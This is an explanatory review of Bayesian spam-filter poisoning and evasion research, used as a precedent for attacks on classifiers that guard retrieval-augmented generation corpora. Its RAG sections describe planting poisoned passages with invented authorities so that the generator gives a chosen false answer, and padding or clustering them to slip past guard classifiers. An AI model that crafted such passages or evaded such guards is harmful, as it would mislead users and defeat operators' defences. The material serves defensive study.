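# Bayesian spam filter poisoning as a precedent for attacks on classifiers that guard retrieval corpora

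## The two kinds of filter and the terms for attacks on them

Bayesian spam filter poisoning means writing spam to mislead a filter that classifies messages by their words. Spammers began doing this in about 2002, as such filters came into wide use. Some added innocent words to their advertisements so that a filter would classify them as legitimate. Researchers then showed that an attacker could also corrupt the filter itself by sending mail that it would later be trained on.

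Developers now face a related problem with language models that look up documents before they answer. Anyone who can add a text to the collection can try to plant a false answer, and one common defence is a classifier that screens texts much as a mail filter screens messages. Two decades of experience with mail filters might therefore show how these classifiers will fail and what will help them. Judging how much of that experience applies requires comparing how the two systems work and accounting for terms the two fields use differently.

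### The naive Bayes mail filter

A mail filter sorts messages into spam, meaning unwanted mail, and ham, meaning legitimate mail. A statistical filter learns from examples of both. It splits each message into tokens, usually words, and counts how many spam and ham messages contain each token. If "unsubscribe" occurs in 300 of 1,000 spam messages and 30 of 1,000 ham messages, it is ten times as common in spam, so its presence in a new message multiplies the odds that the message is spam by ten.

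To combine the evidence of many tokens, the filter applies Bayes' theorem with one simplification: within spam, and within ham, it treats tokens as if they occurred independently of each other. That is plainly false of words like "free" and "money", hence the name naive Bayes. The simplification lets the filter multiply the ratios of the separate tokens, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, give it in this form:

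score = log [ P(spam) / P(ham) ] + Σᵢ log [ P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | ham) ]

The first term reflects how much of the incoming mail is spam. In the sum, xᵢ stands for the presence or absence of token i, and each term is that token's weight. The filter blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. With natural logarithms, "unsubscribe" adds 2.3 to the score. A word such as "meeting", if it occurred in 10 of the spam messages and 100 of the ham messages, would subtract 2.3 and cancel it. The sum doesn't depend on the order of the words or on whether they make sense together. This allows good word attacks, in which a spammer adds words that the filter associates with ham.

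Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, built an early filter of this type. It kept the 500 most informative features and blocked a message only if the computed probability of junk was above 99.9 percent, because losing a legitimate message harms the user far more than seeing an unwanted one. *A Plan for Spam*, an essay by the programmer Paul Graham (2002), brought the idea to a much wider public and described a version that a competent programmer could write in an afternoon or two. In an interview that the computing association USENIX published, Graham said he had not invented the idea and took credit only for a variant that worked well and was easy to implement.

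That variant counted tokens in about 4,000 spam and 4,000 ham messages and gave each token a spam probability. For a new message, it used only the fifteen tokens whose probabilities were furthest from the neutral 0.5. It multiplied the fifteen probabilities, multiplied their complements, and divided the first product by the sum of the two. This amounts to the log-odds sum with even starting odds and only those fifteen tokens. Any message that scored above 0.9 counted as spam. In two of the essay's examples, innocent-looking words lowered a spam's score. One spam contained "madam", at 0.99, but also "shortest", at 0.05, and several other such words, and it scored 0.9027, barely over the threshold. Another got through because it happened to contain "perl", "python" and other words from Graham's own correspondence.

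The counts need labels, which come from users. Graham proposed two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam, each adding the message to the matching collection. Lowd and Meek trained their filters on 500,000 messages that volunteer Hotmail users had labelled. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues assumed an organisation that retrains its filter regularly, say once a week, on the mail that all its members receive. Retraining lets the filter adapt to spammers. Once they disguise a word with an odd spelling, that spelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the word itself. But retraining also puts the attacker's writing into the training data, because spammers wrote the spam that users report.

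### Retrieval-augmented generation and its guards

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers each question using documents fetched for it as well as what the model learned in training. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026) describe the standard sequence in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*. An encoder turns every document in the collection, called the corpus, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. It then does the same for the question. Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The retriever compares the question's vector with those of the documents and returns the k most similar documents, where k is a small number such as five or ten. The language model, called the generator, then writes its answer from the question, these k documents and a standing instruction.

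The rest of the corpus does not affect that answer, so an attacker who wants to change it has to compete only for the k places, however large the corpus is. A poisoned passage is a text planted in the corpus and written so that the retriever picks it for a certain question and the generator then gives the answer the attacker chose. It can look ordinary. The prompt that *ToxicRAG* (2026) uses to produce such passages asks for a natural explanatory paragraph saying that people used to believe the correct answer but that several (invented) authorities have since endorsed a different one.

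A guard classifier can decide either which passages enter the corpus or which ones reach the generator. At ingestion, when a text enters the corpus, the guard examines each document once and adds nothing to the time users wait for an answer, but it has to work without the user's question. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) studies a gate that works around this with a fixed list of sample questions. The gate counts how many of them would retrieve the new document and rejects it if there are too many.

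The alternative is to screen passages after the retriever has picked them. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, call this a query-time admission gate. The gate scores each retrieved passage, then passes it to the generator, blocks it or refers it for further checking. *GuardRAG* (2026) describes a guard in this position that needs no training and no extra calls to a language model. A check at this stage has to run again for every question. On an ordinary desktop processor, Kumar and Sahaym measured about half a second per question for a screen that uses a small language model to test how predictable the text is, and more than seven seconds for one that looks for contradictions between passages.

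How much a guard gains from seeing users' questions depends on the attack, and for at least one attack, detection depends almost entirely on it. Pathak and Sharma planted ten passages around a single target question, each unremarkable by itself, which together took all ten places in the retrieved set. With every detector set to wrongly flag 1 percent of legitimate uploads, the best classifier working at ingestion caught 4.2 percent of the attacks, while a detector that could also observe demand for the question caught all of them. Ten documents clustered around one question have the same geometry as an honest upload on a narrow subject, so a guard that has only the documents and its sample questions can hardly tell the two apart. The result does not cover guards that check where a document came from, but it does show a difference from mail, where the filter always knows a message's recipient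 when judging it.

### Error rates and thresholds

Mail filters and guards make the same two kinds of mistake. The miss rate is the share of bad items that a classifier lets through, and the false-positive rate is the share of good items that it blocks. Take an imaginary guard that has judged 100 poisoned and 1,000 clean passages:

| | Poisoned passages | Clean passages |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 80 | 50 |
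| Let through | 20 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |

Its miss rate is 20 percent (20 in 100), and its false-positive rate is 5 percent (50 in 1,000). In a corpus of a million clean passages and the same 100 poisoned ones, this guard would throw out 50,000 clean passages to stop 80 poisoned ones.

Both rates depend on the threshold. If the operator lowers it, the guard might block 95 of the poisoned passages but also 200 of the clean ones, for a miss rate of 5 percent and a false-positive rate of 20 percent. A classifier's operating point is the threshold it runs at, together with the two error rates it gives there. A miss rate means little without the false-positive rate, since a guard that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. To compare two filters fairly, Lowd and Meek fixed the false-positive rate of both at 10 percent. They conceded that this sounds excessive, but some of it came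 from users who had mislabelled their mail.

A strict-looking threshold also does not guarantee few false positives. The 1998 filter of Sahami and colleagues, working from words alone, had a miss rate of 5.7 percent and a false-positive rate of 6.6 percent on a small test set, even though its threshold for junk was 99.9 percent certainty. Naive Bayes counts related words as separate pieces of evidence, which pushes its probabilities to extremes, and Sahami and colleagues did not trust them as estimates.

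Researchers often summarise a classifier with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. The 100 poisoned and 1,000 clean passages make 100,000 pairs, and if the poisoned passage has the higher score in 95,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.95. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

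A classifier can rank passages well and still fail to block poisoned ones. Suppose that clean passages score below 0.1, poisoned ones score around 0.9, and the guard blocks anything above 0.5. If an attacker edits the poisoned passages until they score 0.3, they all still outrank every clean passage, so the AUROC is still 1, but the guard blocks none of them. Kumar and Sahaym observed something close to this when they padded poisoned medical passages with shuffled filler words. A classifier they had trained kept an AUROC of 0.953, while its miss rate at the deployed threshold reached 98.6 percent. Resetting the threshold to a false-positive rate of 5 percent lowered the miss rate to 32.1 percent. A defender could therefore repair part of the damage, but only if they knew that the threshold had stopped working.

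### Three axes for classifying attacks

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) sorts attacks on learning systems along three independent axes, giving at least eight classes of attack. On the influence axis, a causative attack changes the data from which the classifier learns, while an exploratory attack leaves the classifier unchanged and exploits its mistakes. On the security violation axis, integrity attacks get bad items through, while availability attacks usually get good items blocked. The specificity axis ranges from targeted attacks, aimed at one particular item, to indiscriminate attacks, aimed at a broad class. The mail examples that follow are classified by influence and security violation only.

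| | Integrity: bad items get through | Availability: good items are lost |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Harmless-looking mail teaches the filter to accept a coming spam | Spam full of ordinary words teaches the filter to block ham |
| Exploratory | Innocent words disguise a spam | Forged sender addresses bring the victim a flood of bounced mail |

On the influence axis, causative attacks are more plainly called training poisoning, and exploratory attacks that change an input to get it past a trained classifier are called evasion. Good word attacks are evasion, as is the random-word padding that Lowd and Meek tested as a "dictionary attack". Unfortunately, Nelson and colleagues gave the same name to a form of training poisoning in which spam containing a whole vocabulary makes ordinary words look like signs of spam. Their usage is more helpful. The targeted counterpart of their dictionary attack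 is the focused attack, which aims to get one expected legitimate message blocked.

Barreno and colleagues illustrate the causative attack on integrity, the least familiar of the four, with a sales pitch: "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" Before the campaign, the spammer sends a harmless message: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" The two messages are identical to a filter that only checks which words are present. If the filter learns the harmless message as ham before the pitch arrives, it may let the pitch through.

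### Two meanings of poisoning

In the older usage, which the US standards agency NIST still follows, poisoning always means interference with learning. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), places poisoning attacks in the training stage and evasion attacks in the deployment stage, and lists the 2008 work on spam filters among the first poisoning attacks. It treats control over documents that a model reads while running as a separate capability, "resource control".

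Writers on RAG use "poisoning" differently. *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) defines data poisoning as adding a set of adversarial documents to the knowledge base without changing the retriever or the generator. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also uses "data poisoning" and notes that the attacker need not touch any model's weights. Tran and colleagues use a less misleading term, "corpus poisoning". They describe the planted documents as misleading evidence and distinguish them from training-time backdoors, which require the attacker to tamper with the training of the retriever or the generator.

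A poisoned passage is a different kind of attack on the guard than on the generator. It tries to evade the guard without changing it, which Barreno and colleagues call an exploratory attack on integrity, and it is usually targeted. For the generator, the passage is corrupted evidence that can lead a sound model to a false answer. Once an operator finds the passage and deletes it, the retriever can no longer return it. But deleting a poisoned message from a mailbox does not repair a spam filter that has already counted its words. Someone has to remove the message from the training data and recompute the counts.

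Corpus poisoning becomes training poisoning only if the guard later learns from the planted text, which can happen unintentionally. Many guards set their thresholds from a sample of passages presumed clean, and Kumar and Sahaym assume in their tests that an attacker wrote none of that sample. This assumption no longer holds if the defender refreshes the sample from the live corpus, because poisoned passages that slipped in earlier are then treated as clean. In one respect this is worse than the case of mail, because a poisoned passage that has got past the guard already has the equivalent of a ham label. Nelson and colleagues restricted their attacker to messages that the victim correctly labels as spam, and remarked that messages labelled as ham might allow stronger attacks that put spam in the inbox.

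## Getting spam delivered by adding innocent words

Good word attacks work because the filter's score is a sum, so enough words with negative weights will offset the words that mark the message as spam. Spammers have difficulty finding such words when they can't see the filter's weights.

### How many words it takes

Lowd and Meek set the threshold of their filters to block 10 percent of ham, then rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam scored 1 unit above the threshold. Adding words whose weights total -1 gets that message delivered, and would do the same for the half of blocked spam that scores lower. A word that weighs -0.01 provides 1 percent of the reduction the median message needs.

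They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter on their 500,000 Hotmail messages. Both filters add up word weights, but naive Bayes computes each weight from that word's own counts, while maximum-entropy training adjusts all the weights together to separate spam from ham as well as possible. At the same false-positive rate, the maximum-entropy filter missed 31 percent less spam.

The maximum-entropy filter was more accurate than the naive Bayes filter, but it also had more extreme weights. The most innocent feature in naive Bayes had a weight of -0.1329, so eight words of that strength would get the median spam through (8 × 0.1329 = 1.06). The most innocent feature in maximum entropy had a weight of -0.6346, so two such words would be enough. A spammer could not do this well in practice, because only one feature has the strongest weight and some of the roughly 290,000 features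 came from message headers. With features of average innocence, weighted about -0.024 in naive Bayes and -0.023 in maximum entropy, the attack would take 42 words against naive Bayes and 44 against maximum entropy. The maximum-entropy filter was therefore much more exposed to an attacker who found the best words, but about equally exposed to one who found average ones. Lowd and Meek also briefly tried a threshold that blocked only 5 percent of ham, which made the filters easier to attack.

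### Why random words fail

The easiest source of extra words is a dictionary. Graham (2002) argued in *Will Filters Kill Spam?* that random-word padding would not work against his own filter, which judged a message by its fifteen most telling tokens. Neutral words like "onion" cannot displace "viagra" from those fifteen, however many the spammer adds. By the following summer he was receiving spam padded with random words, and also spam with long passages from books or news-agency articles attached. Graham (2003) reported in *So Far, So Good* that neither method helped the spammers much. Most of the random words had never occurred in his mail, and the borrowed passages resembled neither spam nor anything his correspondents wrote.

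A filter that adds up the weights of every word lacks the protection of the fifteen-token limit, but adding random words can make spam less likely to get past it. Lowd and Meek averaged the weights of the roughly 23,000 dictionary words that appeared in their filters, and the average was on the spam side. Adding 132 random words would be expected to raise the median blocked spam's score by one unit, doubling its distance above the naive Bayes threshold. The same effect took 555 words in the maximum-entropy filter.

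Earlier padding was probably the cause. By 2004 most email was spam and much of it already contained random words, so an unusual word was more likely to have come from a spammer than from a friend. In August 2003 Graham still thought that spam used a slightly narrower vocabulary than ham, which would have given spammers a small advantage from adding random words. They seem to have eliminated that advantage within a year by all adding them.

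### Words that are innocent to one person

Graham argued in 2002 that to outweigh the incriminating words, a spammer needs words that appear disproportionately often in the recipient's legitimate mail. These are the names of friends and family and the terms people use at work. They differ for every recipient, and he thought spammers had no way to discover them.

John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source mail filter POPFile, tested this attack on his own mail and presented the results at a conference at MIT in 2004. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) recounts that he first added random words to a short spam without giving the imaginary spammer any feedback, and only 0.04 percent of the messages got through. He then put a web bug in each message. This is a remote image that the recipient's mail program downloads when it displays the message, which lets the sender know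 it was delivered. He used the words from the successful messages to train a second Bayesian filter on the attacker's side. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this produced a short list of words that could get a spam delivered.

The words that worked surprised Graham-Cumming. According to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004), they included "Berkshire", "Marriott" and "wireless", and any one of them was enough to get the spam through. The programmer Tim Peters guessed that Graham-Cumming might have attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. In *spam classification breaker*, a mailing-list discussion of the test, Peters (2004) argued that the odd list showed why personal filters are hard to beat, since "Berkshire" carried no weight in his own filter. A spammer would have to repeat the laborious search for each victim, and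 the victim could block the search by turning off remote images.

But spammers can sometimes find a victim's private words in public. In the same discussion, Graham-Cumming said he had also looked at the uncommon words near his email address on the internet, and around 40 percent of them were "pure ham" to his filter (*spam classification breaker*, 2004). This worked less well than the web bugs, but the programs spammers already used to collect addresses from web pages could collect the neighbouring words too. Peters had seen a simpler trick, though very rarely, in which the spammer replies to something the victim has posted to a public mailing list and quotes the whole post, so that the victim's own vocabulary gets the advertisement past the filter. He doubted that it sold much, because someone who opens an apparent reply and finds an advertisement is more likely to be annoyed than to buy.

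### Common words and the SpamBayes dispute

A spammer who cannot learn a person's private words might try words that nearly everyone uses. Wittel and Wu tested this in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) against two open-source filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, which they trained on public collections of 3,000 spam and 3,000 ham messages. They took a very short spam advertising spyware removal, which both filters caught, and made 1,000 versions of it at each of several padding lengths. One set used random dictionary words as padding, and the other used common English words from a list from which they had removed the spammy ones.

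CRM114, which looks at sequences of words as well as single ones, caught every version. SpamBayes, which can also return the verdict "unsure", did not:

| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / ham | Common words: spam / unsure / ham |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

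Graham-Cumming later summarised this as 50 common words getting a spam past SpamBayes, which overstates the attack's effectiveness. Fifty words made the filter unsure, and it took about 100 to make it classify the spam as ham. Adding the original, unpadded spam to the training data helped only a little. After that, 735 of the versions with 100 common words still passed as ham, as did all of the versions with 200.

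SpamBayes developers objected that the test was unrealistic. The spam's only headers were the sender and subject lines, while real mail also has headers recording the servers that handled it, and filters rely heavily on these. Pitt (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, a thread on the developers' mailing list, argued that three thousand ham messages from a public collection probably contain many more common words than one person's mail does, which would make those words look more innocent to the test filter than to a real user's.

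Tony Meyer, another participant, separated the two explanations by rerunning the test with the same bare message and different training mail. With public training mail, Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, got much the same result as Wittel and Wu. Adding 100 common words got 781 of 1,000 versions classified as ham, and adding 200 got 986 through. When he trained the filter on his own mail, it classified none as ham at any length tested, from 10 to 400 added words, under any of three training schemes, though it rated up to 903 of 1,000 as unsure. The headers were missing in both runs, so they cannot account for the difference. Common words are innocent on average, but a filter trained on one person's mail scores them by how they appear in that mail. One man's mailbox is a small sample, but this is the most direct test of Graham's argument among these experiments, and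 it supports him.

POPFile lacked this protection because it applied a token's weight every time the token occurred, whereas SpamBayes notes only whether a token is present. Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, took a real spam that POPFile had caught and added the word "one" a thousand times. In that filter's training data, "one" was only weak evidence of ham, with a probability of 0.536 for ham and 0.464 for spam, so each repetition multiplied the odds of spam by 0.867. The odds started at about 5,800 to 1, and a thousand repetitions reduced them to practically zero. About sixty would have made them even.

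This attack needs no private vocabulary. Guillion and Graham-Cumming examined the data of long-time POPFile users and found that between 50 and 80 percent of the hundred most common English words that POPFile did not already ignore leaned towards ham. A spammer who picked one of these words at random would therefore succeed at least half the time, whereas users normally reported that POPFile missed less than 1 percent of spam. POPFile could easily repair the weakness by capping the number of times it counted a word in one message, ignoring more of the common words, or ignoring words with probabilities close to 0.5.

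### Word lists for a shared filter

Lowd and Meek's filters were trained on many users' mail and shared by everyone, so they couldn't rely on words specific to one person's mail for protection. Lowd and Meek first asked how well a spammer could do without access to the filter.

Adding the most frequent words of ordinary English to spam was not very effective, because those words are also frequent in spam. Lowd and Meek compiled lists of frequent words from Reuters news articles, written English, spoken English and posts to Usenet discussion groups. They then used the filter's weights to calculate how many words from each list it would take to get the median blocked spam delivered. Against naive Bayes, it would take between 898 and 1,920 words, depending on the list.

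Ranking words by their frequency in ordinary English divided by their frequency in spam works much better. Anyone can compute this ratio because public archives of spam exist, and it closely resembles how a naive Bayes filter weights words. With Reuters articles as the sample of ordinary English, 112 words were enough against naive Bayes. The best result against the maximum-entropy filter was 149 words, using the Usenet list.

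Those two figures make the attack look somewhat easier than it is. Reuters was the best source against naive Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, where it needed 735 words, and for Usenet it was the other way round. A spammer without feedback would not know which source to choose. The choice hardly mattered against naive Bayes, though, because even the worst of the four sources needed only 257 words.

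### Searching near the decision boundary

A spammer who can open an account behind the filter doesn't have to rely on guesswork, because they can send test messages and see which ones it blocks. Graham-Cumming did this by adding random groups of words, hoping that a whole group would be strong enough to get a message through. If the filter blocks every message, the spammer learns almost nothing.

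Lowd and Meek improved the attack by starting from a message that the filter only just blocks. Suppose a word has a weight of -0.02. Adding it to the median blocked spam, which scores 1 above the threshold, reduces that margin to 0.98, so the filter still blocks the message. If the message is only 0.01 above the threshold, the same word gets it through. One test near the threshold is therefore enough to show whether a word is good.

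An attacker can easily find such a message by taking one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks, then turning the first into the second a word at a time. The attacker removes words that the spam lacks, then adds words that it has, submitting each version to the filter until the verdict changes from ham to spam. The versions just before and after the change differ by one word, so both are usually close to the threshold.

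The attacker then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the version that is barely spam, and lists each word that makes it pass until the list is long enough. Lowd and Meek called this the First-N attack. Their Best-N attack also looks for the strongest good words. It adds a good word and a spammy word together to the barely-spam message. If the message passes, the good word outweighs the spammy one. Repeating this test with different spammy words separates the strong good words from the weak.

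The table gives the number of words needed to free half of the blocked spam, with the average number of test messages in brackets:

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best list without queries | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum-entropy filter's larger weights now made it easier to fool. Even the First-N search, which needs fewer queries, did better against it than the Best-N search did against naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek retrained the filter to favour smaller weights, and attacks then needed 60 to 100 percent more words. It was still easier to fool than naive Bayes, and they expected that shrinking the weights further would reduce accuracy on ordinary mail.

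Whether 62,000 test messages are too many depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 would be reasonable for a word list that gets 10 million spams delivered, while even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that guards 1,000 accounts. The attack is therefore worthwhile against a large shared filter but not a personal one. Graham-Cumming considered feedback attacks trivial to defeat, since an operator can suppress bounce messages and users can turn off remote images. These measures work if the spammer has to learn from other people's mailboxes, but they don't stop a spammer who reads the results in their own account. Lowd and Meek also considered a filter that sometimes gives a wrong verdict on purpose, but this causes more mistakes on everyone's mail, and the attacker can get around it by sending each test several times and averaging the results.

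In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) examined the theory behind this kind of search. Their attacker wants to disguise one particular spam with as few changes as possible. They proved that, for filters that look only at which words are present, even finding out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The attacker can instead use a simple procedure that doesn't require this knowledge. It keeps undoing changes, or replacing two changes with one, for as long as the message still passes. This always ends with at most twice the minimum number of changes and needs a manageable number of queries.

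In tests on the Hotmail filters, the search did better than this guarantee, never needing more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. Disguising a spam message took a median of 23 changes against naive Bayes and 10 against maximum entropy. The search needed many queries, a median of 261,000 against naive Bayes, but restricting it to 1,000 common words cut that to 25,000 and raised the number of changes only to 34. These figures exclude the 16.3 percent of naive Bayes runs and 27.6 percent of maximum-entropy runs in which the search never found a starting pair of messages near the boundary. Lowd and Meek thought that a real attacker could usually overcome this problem by starting from different messages.

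### Retraining on the padded spam

Frequent retraining was the only defence Lowd and Meek considered that they found effective. Once many spams contain the same good words, a retrained filter counts those words as evidence of spam. Detecting the padding as a list of unrelated words seemed less promising, because a spammer could search the internet for ordinary paragraphs that contain many good words and use those instead.

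They tested retraining as a defense against both searches, First-N and Best-N. Each attack had a list of 1,000 good words and added them to a spam message in random order, one at a time, until the message passed. If 100 words were not enough, the attacker sent the original message. Before retraining, First-N lists reduced the amount of spam the naive Bayes filter blocked by 62.52 percent, and Best-N lists reduced it by 87.22 percent. For the maximum-entropy filter, the reductions were 99.76 and 99.94 percent.

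Lowd and Meek then split their 10,000 test messages in half. They padded the spam in one half, added that half to the training data with correct labels, and retrained the filters. Because 5,000 messages would have little effect alongside the original 500,000, they included the new ones several times. When they tested the retrained filters on the other half, the loss caused by the attacks was gone. Naive Bayes blocked 0.02 percent more spam under the First-N attack than it had before any attack, and 1.38 percent more under Best-N. The maximum-entropy filter also came within a third of a percent of its original performance.

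The result shows that retraining can counter a known list of good words while the filter still catches ordinary spam. It is much weaker evidence about a continuing contest, because the retrained filters were tested on padding from the same 1,000-word lists they had just learned from. A real spammer would notice that delivery had collapsed and search for a new list. By Lowd and Meek's figures, that takes about 3,000 queries against the original naive Bayes filter, and many of those can run in parallel. They did not measure how many queries it would take against a retrained filter, or how good the new words would be. They also tried different numbers of copies of the new messages and kept the number that worked best on the test data, so the results look somewhat better than an operator could count on.

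Lowd and Meek called their experiments preliminary and wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that retraining is faster than the spammers' search for new words. In *Adversarial Learning*, they listed as an open question whether what an attacker learns about a filter today will still be useful tomorrow.

### Anticipating the spammer's move

Retraining responds to an attack after it happens. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) proposes a filter that predicts how a spammer would disguise each message. The paper models filtering as a game in which both players have gains and losses. In the simplest version, the spammer gains 20 units for each spam delivered and loses 1 for each word added, so the spammer can add up to 20 words without a net loss.

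The spammer moves first. For a spam that naive Bayes would block, they look for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold:

minimise Σ (cost of each change), subject to Σ (reduction in score from each change) ≥ distance above the threshold

If every added word costs the same, the spammer's best strategy is to add the most innocent words first and stop as soon as the message passes the filter. If the cheapest change that would get the message through costs more than a delivery is worth, the spammer leaves the message unchanged.

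The filter then reasons backwards. On seeing an innocent-looking message, it asks which spams the spammer would have turned into exactly this one, and adds up their probabilities:

P(message | spam, after disguise) = Σ P(original | spam), over all originals whose best disguise is this message

An undisguised spam message counts as its own original. The sum over possible originals is practical to estimate because an optimal disguise is recognisable. It contains no unnecessary changes, so undoing any one change would make the filter classify the message as spam again.

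Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spams when they were undisguised and all 481 when the spammer could add words. The filter that anticipated the disguise missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail, while the ordinary filter had blocked two legitimate messages. When the spammer could replace words with synonyms, the filter that anticipated this missed 164 spams and the ordinary filter missed 408.

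Lowd and Meek objected that the model assumes a spammer who knows the filter completely and plays perfectly, yet is unaware that the filter has adjusted to them. Dalvi and colleagues had conceded that the players would probably not know each other's parameters in practice. Complete knowledge makes the simulated spammer more dangerous than a real one, so the loss of all 481 spams is close to a worst case. The spammer's unawareness is a more serious problem for the defence, because it makes the simulated spammer easier to catch. The adjusted filter looks for messages that would no longer pass if a single change were undone. A spammer who added a few more good words than necessary would avoid this pattern with little extra effort.

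Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, which Lowd and Meek's retraining test did not do. In each round, the spammer trained a new naive Bayes model on the filter's latest classifications and chose the words that worked best against that model. The anticipating filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the game never reached a stable state. Words that the spammer used heavily in one round counted as signs of spam in the next model, so the spammer dropped them. Once they were absent from a round's spam, they became good words again, and the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

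The swing depends on the model learning only from the latest round of attacks. Lowd and Meek's retrained filter kept its original 500,000 messages. If a filter also kept the padded spam from earlier attacks, an old word list should take longer to become effective again. But Lowd and Meek had to enter the newest messages repeatedly to make retraining work, and giving more weight to the latest attack leaves less for earlier ones.

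## Corrupting a filter through the mail it learns from

Retraining restored Lowd and Meek's filters because it turned the spammers' good words into evidence of spam, but legitimate mail contains those words too. When a user correctly reports a spam full of ordinary words, the filter raises each word's spam score, and the next email from a colleague looks a little more like spam. In the SpamBayes developers' discussion of common-word padding, Pitt predicted that once enough spam contained such words, further training would make them neutral or even "spammy".

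In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) measured how adding common words to spam affects a filter trained on it. They used the same 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spams as Dalvi and colleagues. To the body of every spam they added 100 words drawn at random from the 1,000 most common English words, and they added two more to the subject line. A naive Bayes filter trained on this mail caught all of the padded spam, slightly more than it had caught without padding. But its precision, the share of blocked messages that are spam, fell from 84.7 to 67.1 percent. That works out to about 235 blocked legitimate messages instead of 87, or a false-positive rate of 9.8 percent instead of 3.6. The precision of a version that used only the more informative words also fell, from 94.5 to 84.5 percent.

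These filters had never seen unpadded spam. Stern and colleagues expected the effect to be much slower on filters already in use, because a few new messages hardly change counts accumulated over a long time. Nelson and colleagues later found that an attacker who writes messages specifically to corrupt the filter needs surprisingly few of them.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes because it relies on learning alone and was popular, with over 700,000 downloads. BogoFilter and the learning component of SpamAssassin use the same algorithm and differ mainly in how they split a message into tokens.

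SpamBayes starts with a raw score for each token w:

P(w) = spam share of w / (spam share of w + ham share of w)

The spam share of w is the proportion of training spam messages that contain w, and the ham share is the proportion of training ham messages that contain it. If 3 percent of spam and 1 percent of ham contain w, its raw score is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

A word that has occurred only once, in a spam, would get a raw score of 1, which is far too confident. SpamBayes therefore pulls each score towards a neutral value x:

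f(w) = [ s · x + N(w) · P(w) ] / [ s + N(w) ]

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets the strength of the pull. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, gives defaults of x = 0.5 and s = 1, which have the same effect as adding one message with a neutral score. The word that occurred once in spam then scores 0.75, and the pull weakens as the word appears in more messages.

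To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its tokens, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. As Peters (2003), in *Back to language issue (long)*, pointed out, an unknown word scores 0.5, so gibberish has no effect on the verdict, although it does bloat the database. The filter then combines the scores of the chosen tokens by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent significance tests:

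S = 1 − F( −2 Σ ln f(w) )

H = 1 − F( −2 Σ ln [1 − f(w)] )

message score = (1 + S − H) / 2

F is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, where n is the number of tokens used. If the token scores were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, S would be the chance that their product was at least as low as this message's. Many innocent words make the product very small, so S is close to 0. Similarly, many incriminating words bring H close to 0. By default, SpamBayes classifies a message as ham if its score is 0.15 or less, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. A message with strong evidence on both sides has both S and H near 0 and scores about 0.5, which helps explain why Wittel and Wu's padded spam was so often classified as unsure.

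Nelson and colleagues consider an unsure verdict on ham nearly as bad for the user as a wrong one. If the mail program moves unsure messages to a separate folder, the user has to search that folder for legitimate mail, and if it leaves them in the inbox, the user sees more spam.

### What 101 attack messages do to a word

Suppose a filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages. An attacker then sends 101 messages that all contain the same two words, and the user correctly labels them as spam.

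One of the words is fairly common in the user's legitimate mail, occurring in 200 ham and 10 spam messages, so its raw score is 10 / (10 + 200), or 0.05. After the attack it occurs in 111 of 5,101 spam messages, which is 2.2 percent, against 4 percent of ham. Its score rises to 0.35, which is still a sign of ham but a much weaker one. The other word, perhaps the name of a small supplier, occurs in 5 ham messages and no spam. After the attack it occurs in 2 percent of spam but only 0.1 percent of ham, and its score rises from 0 to 0.95.

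| Occurrences before the attack | Raw score before | Raw score after | Attack messages needed to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ham, 10 spam | 0.05 | 0.35 | about 198 |
| 5 ham, 0 spam | 0.00 | 0.95 | about 5 |

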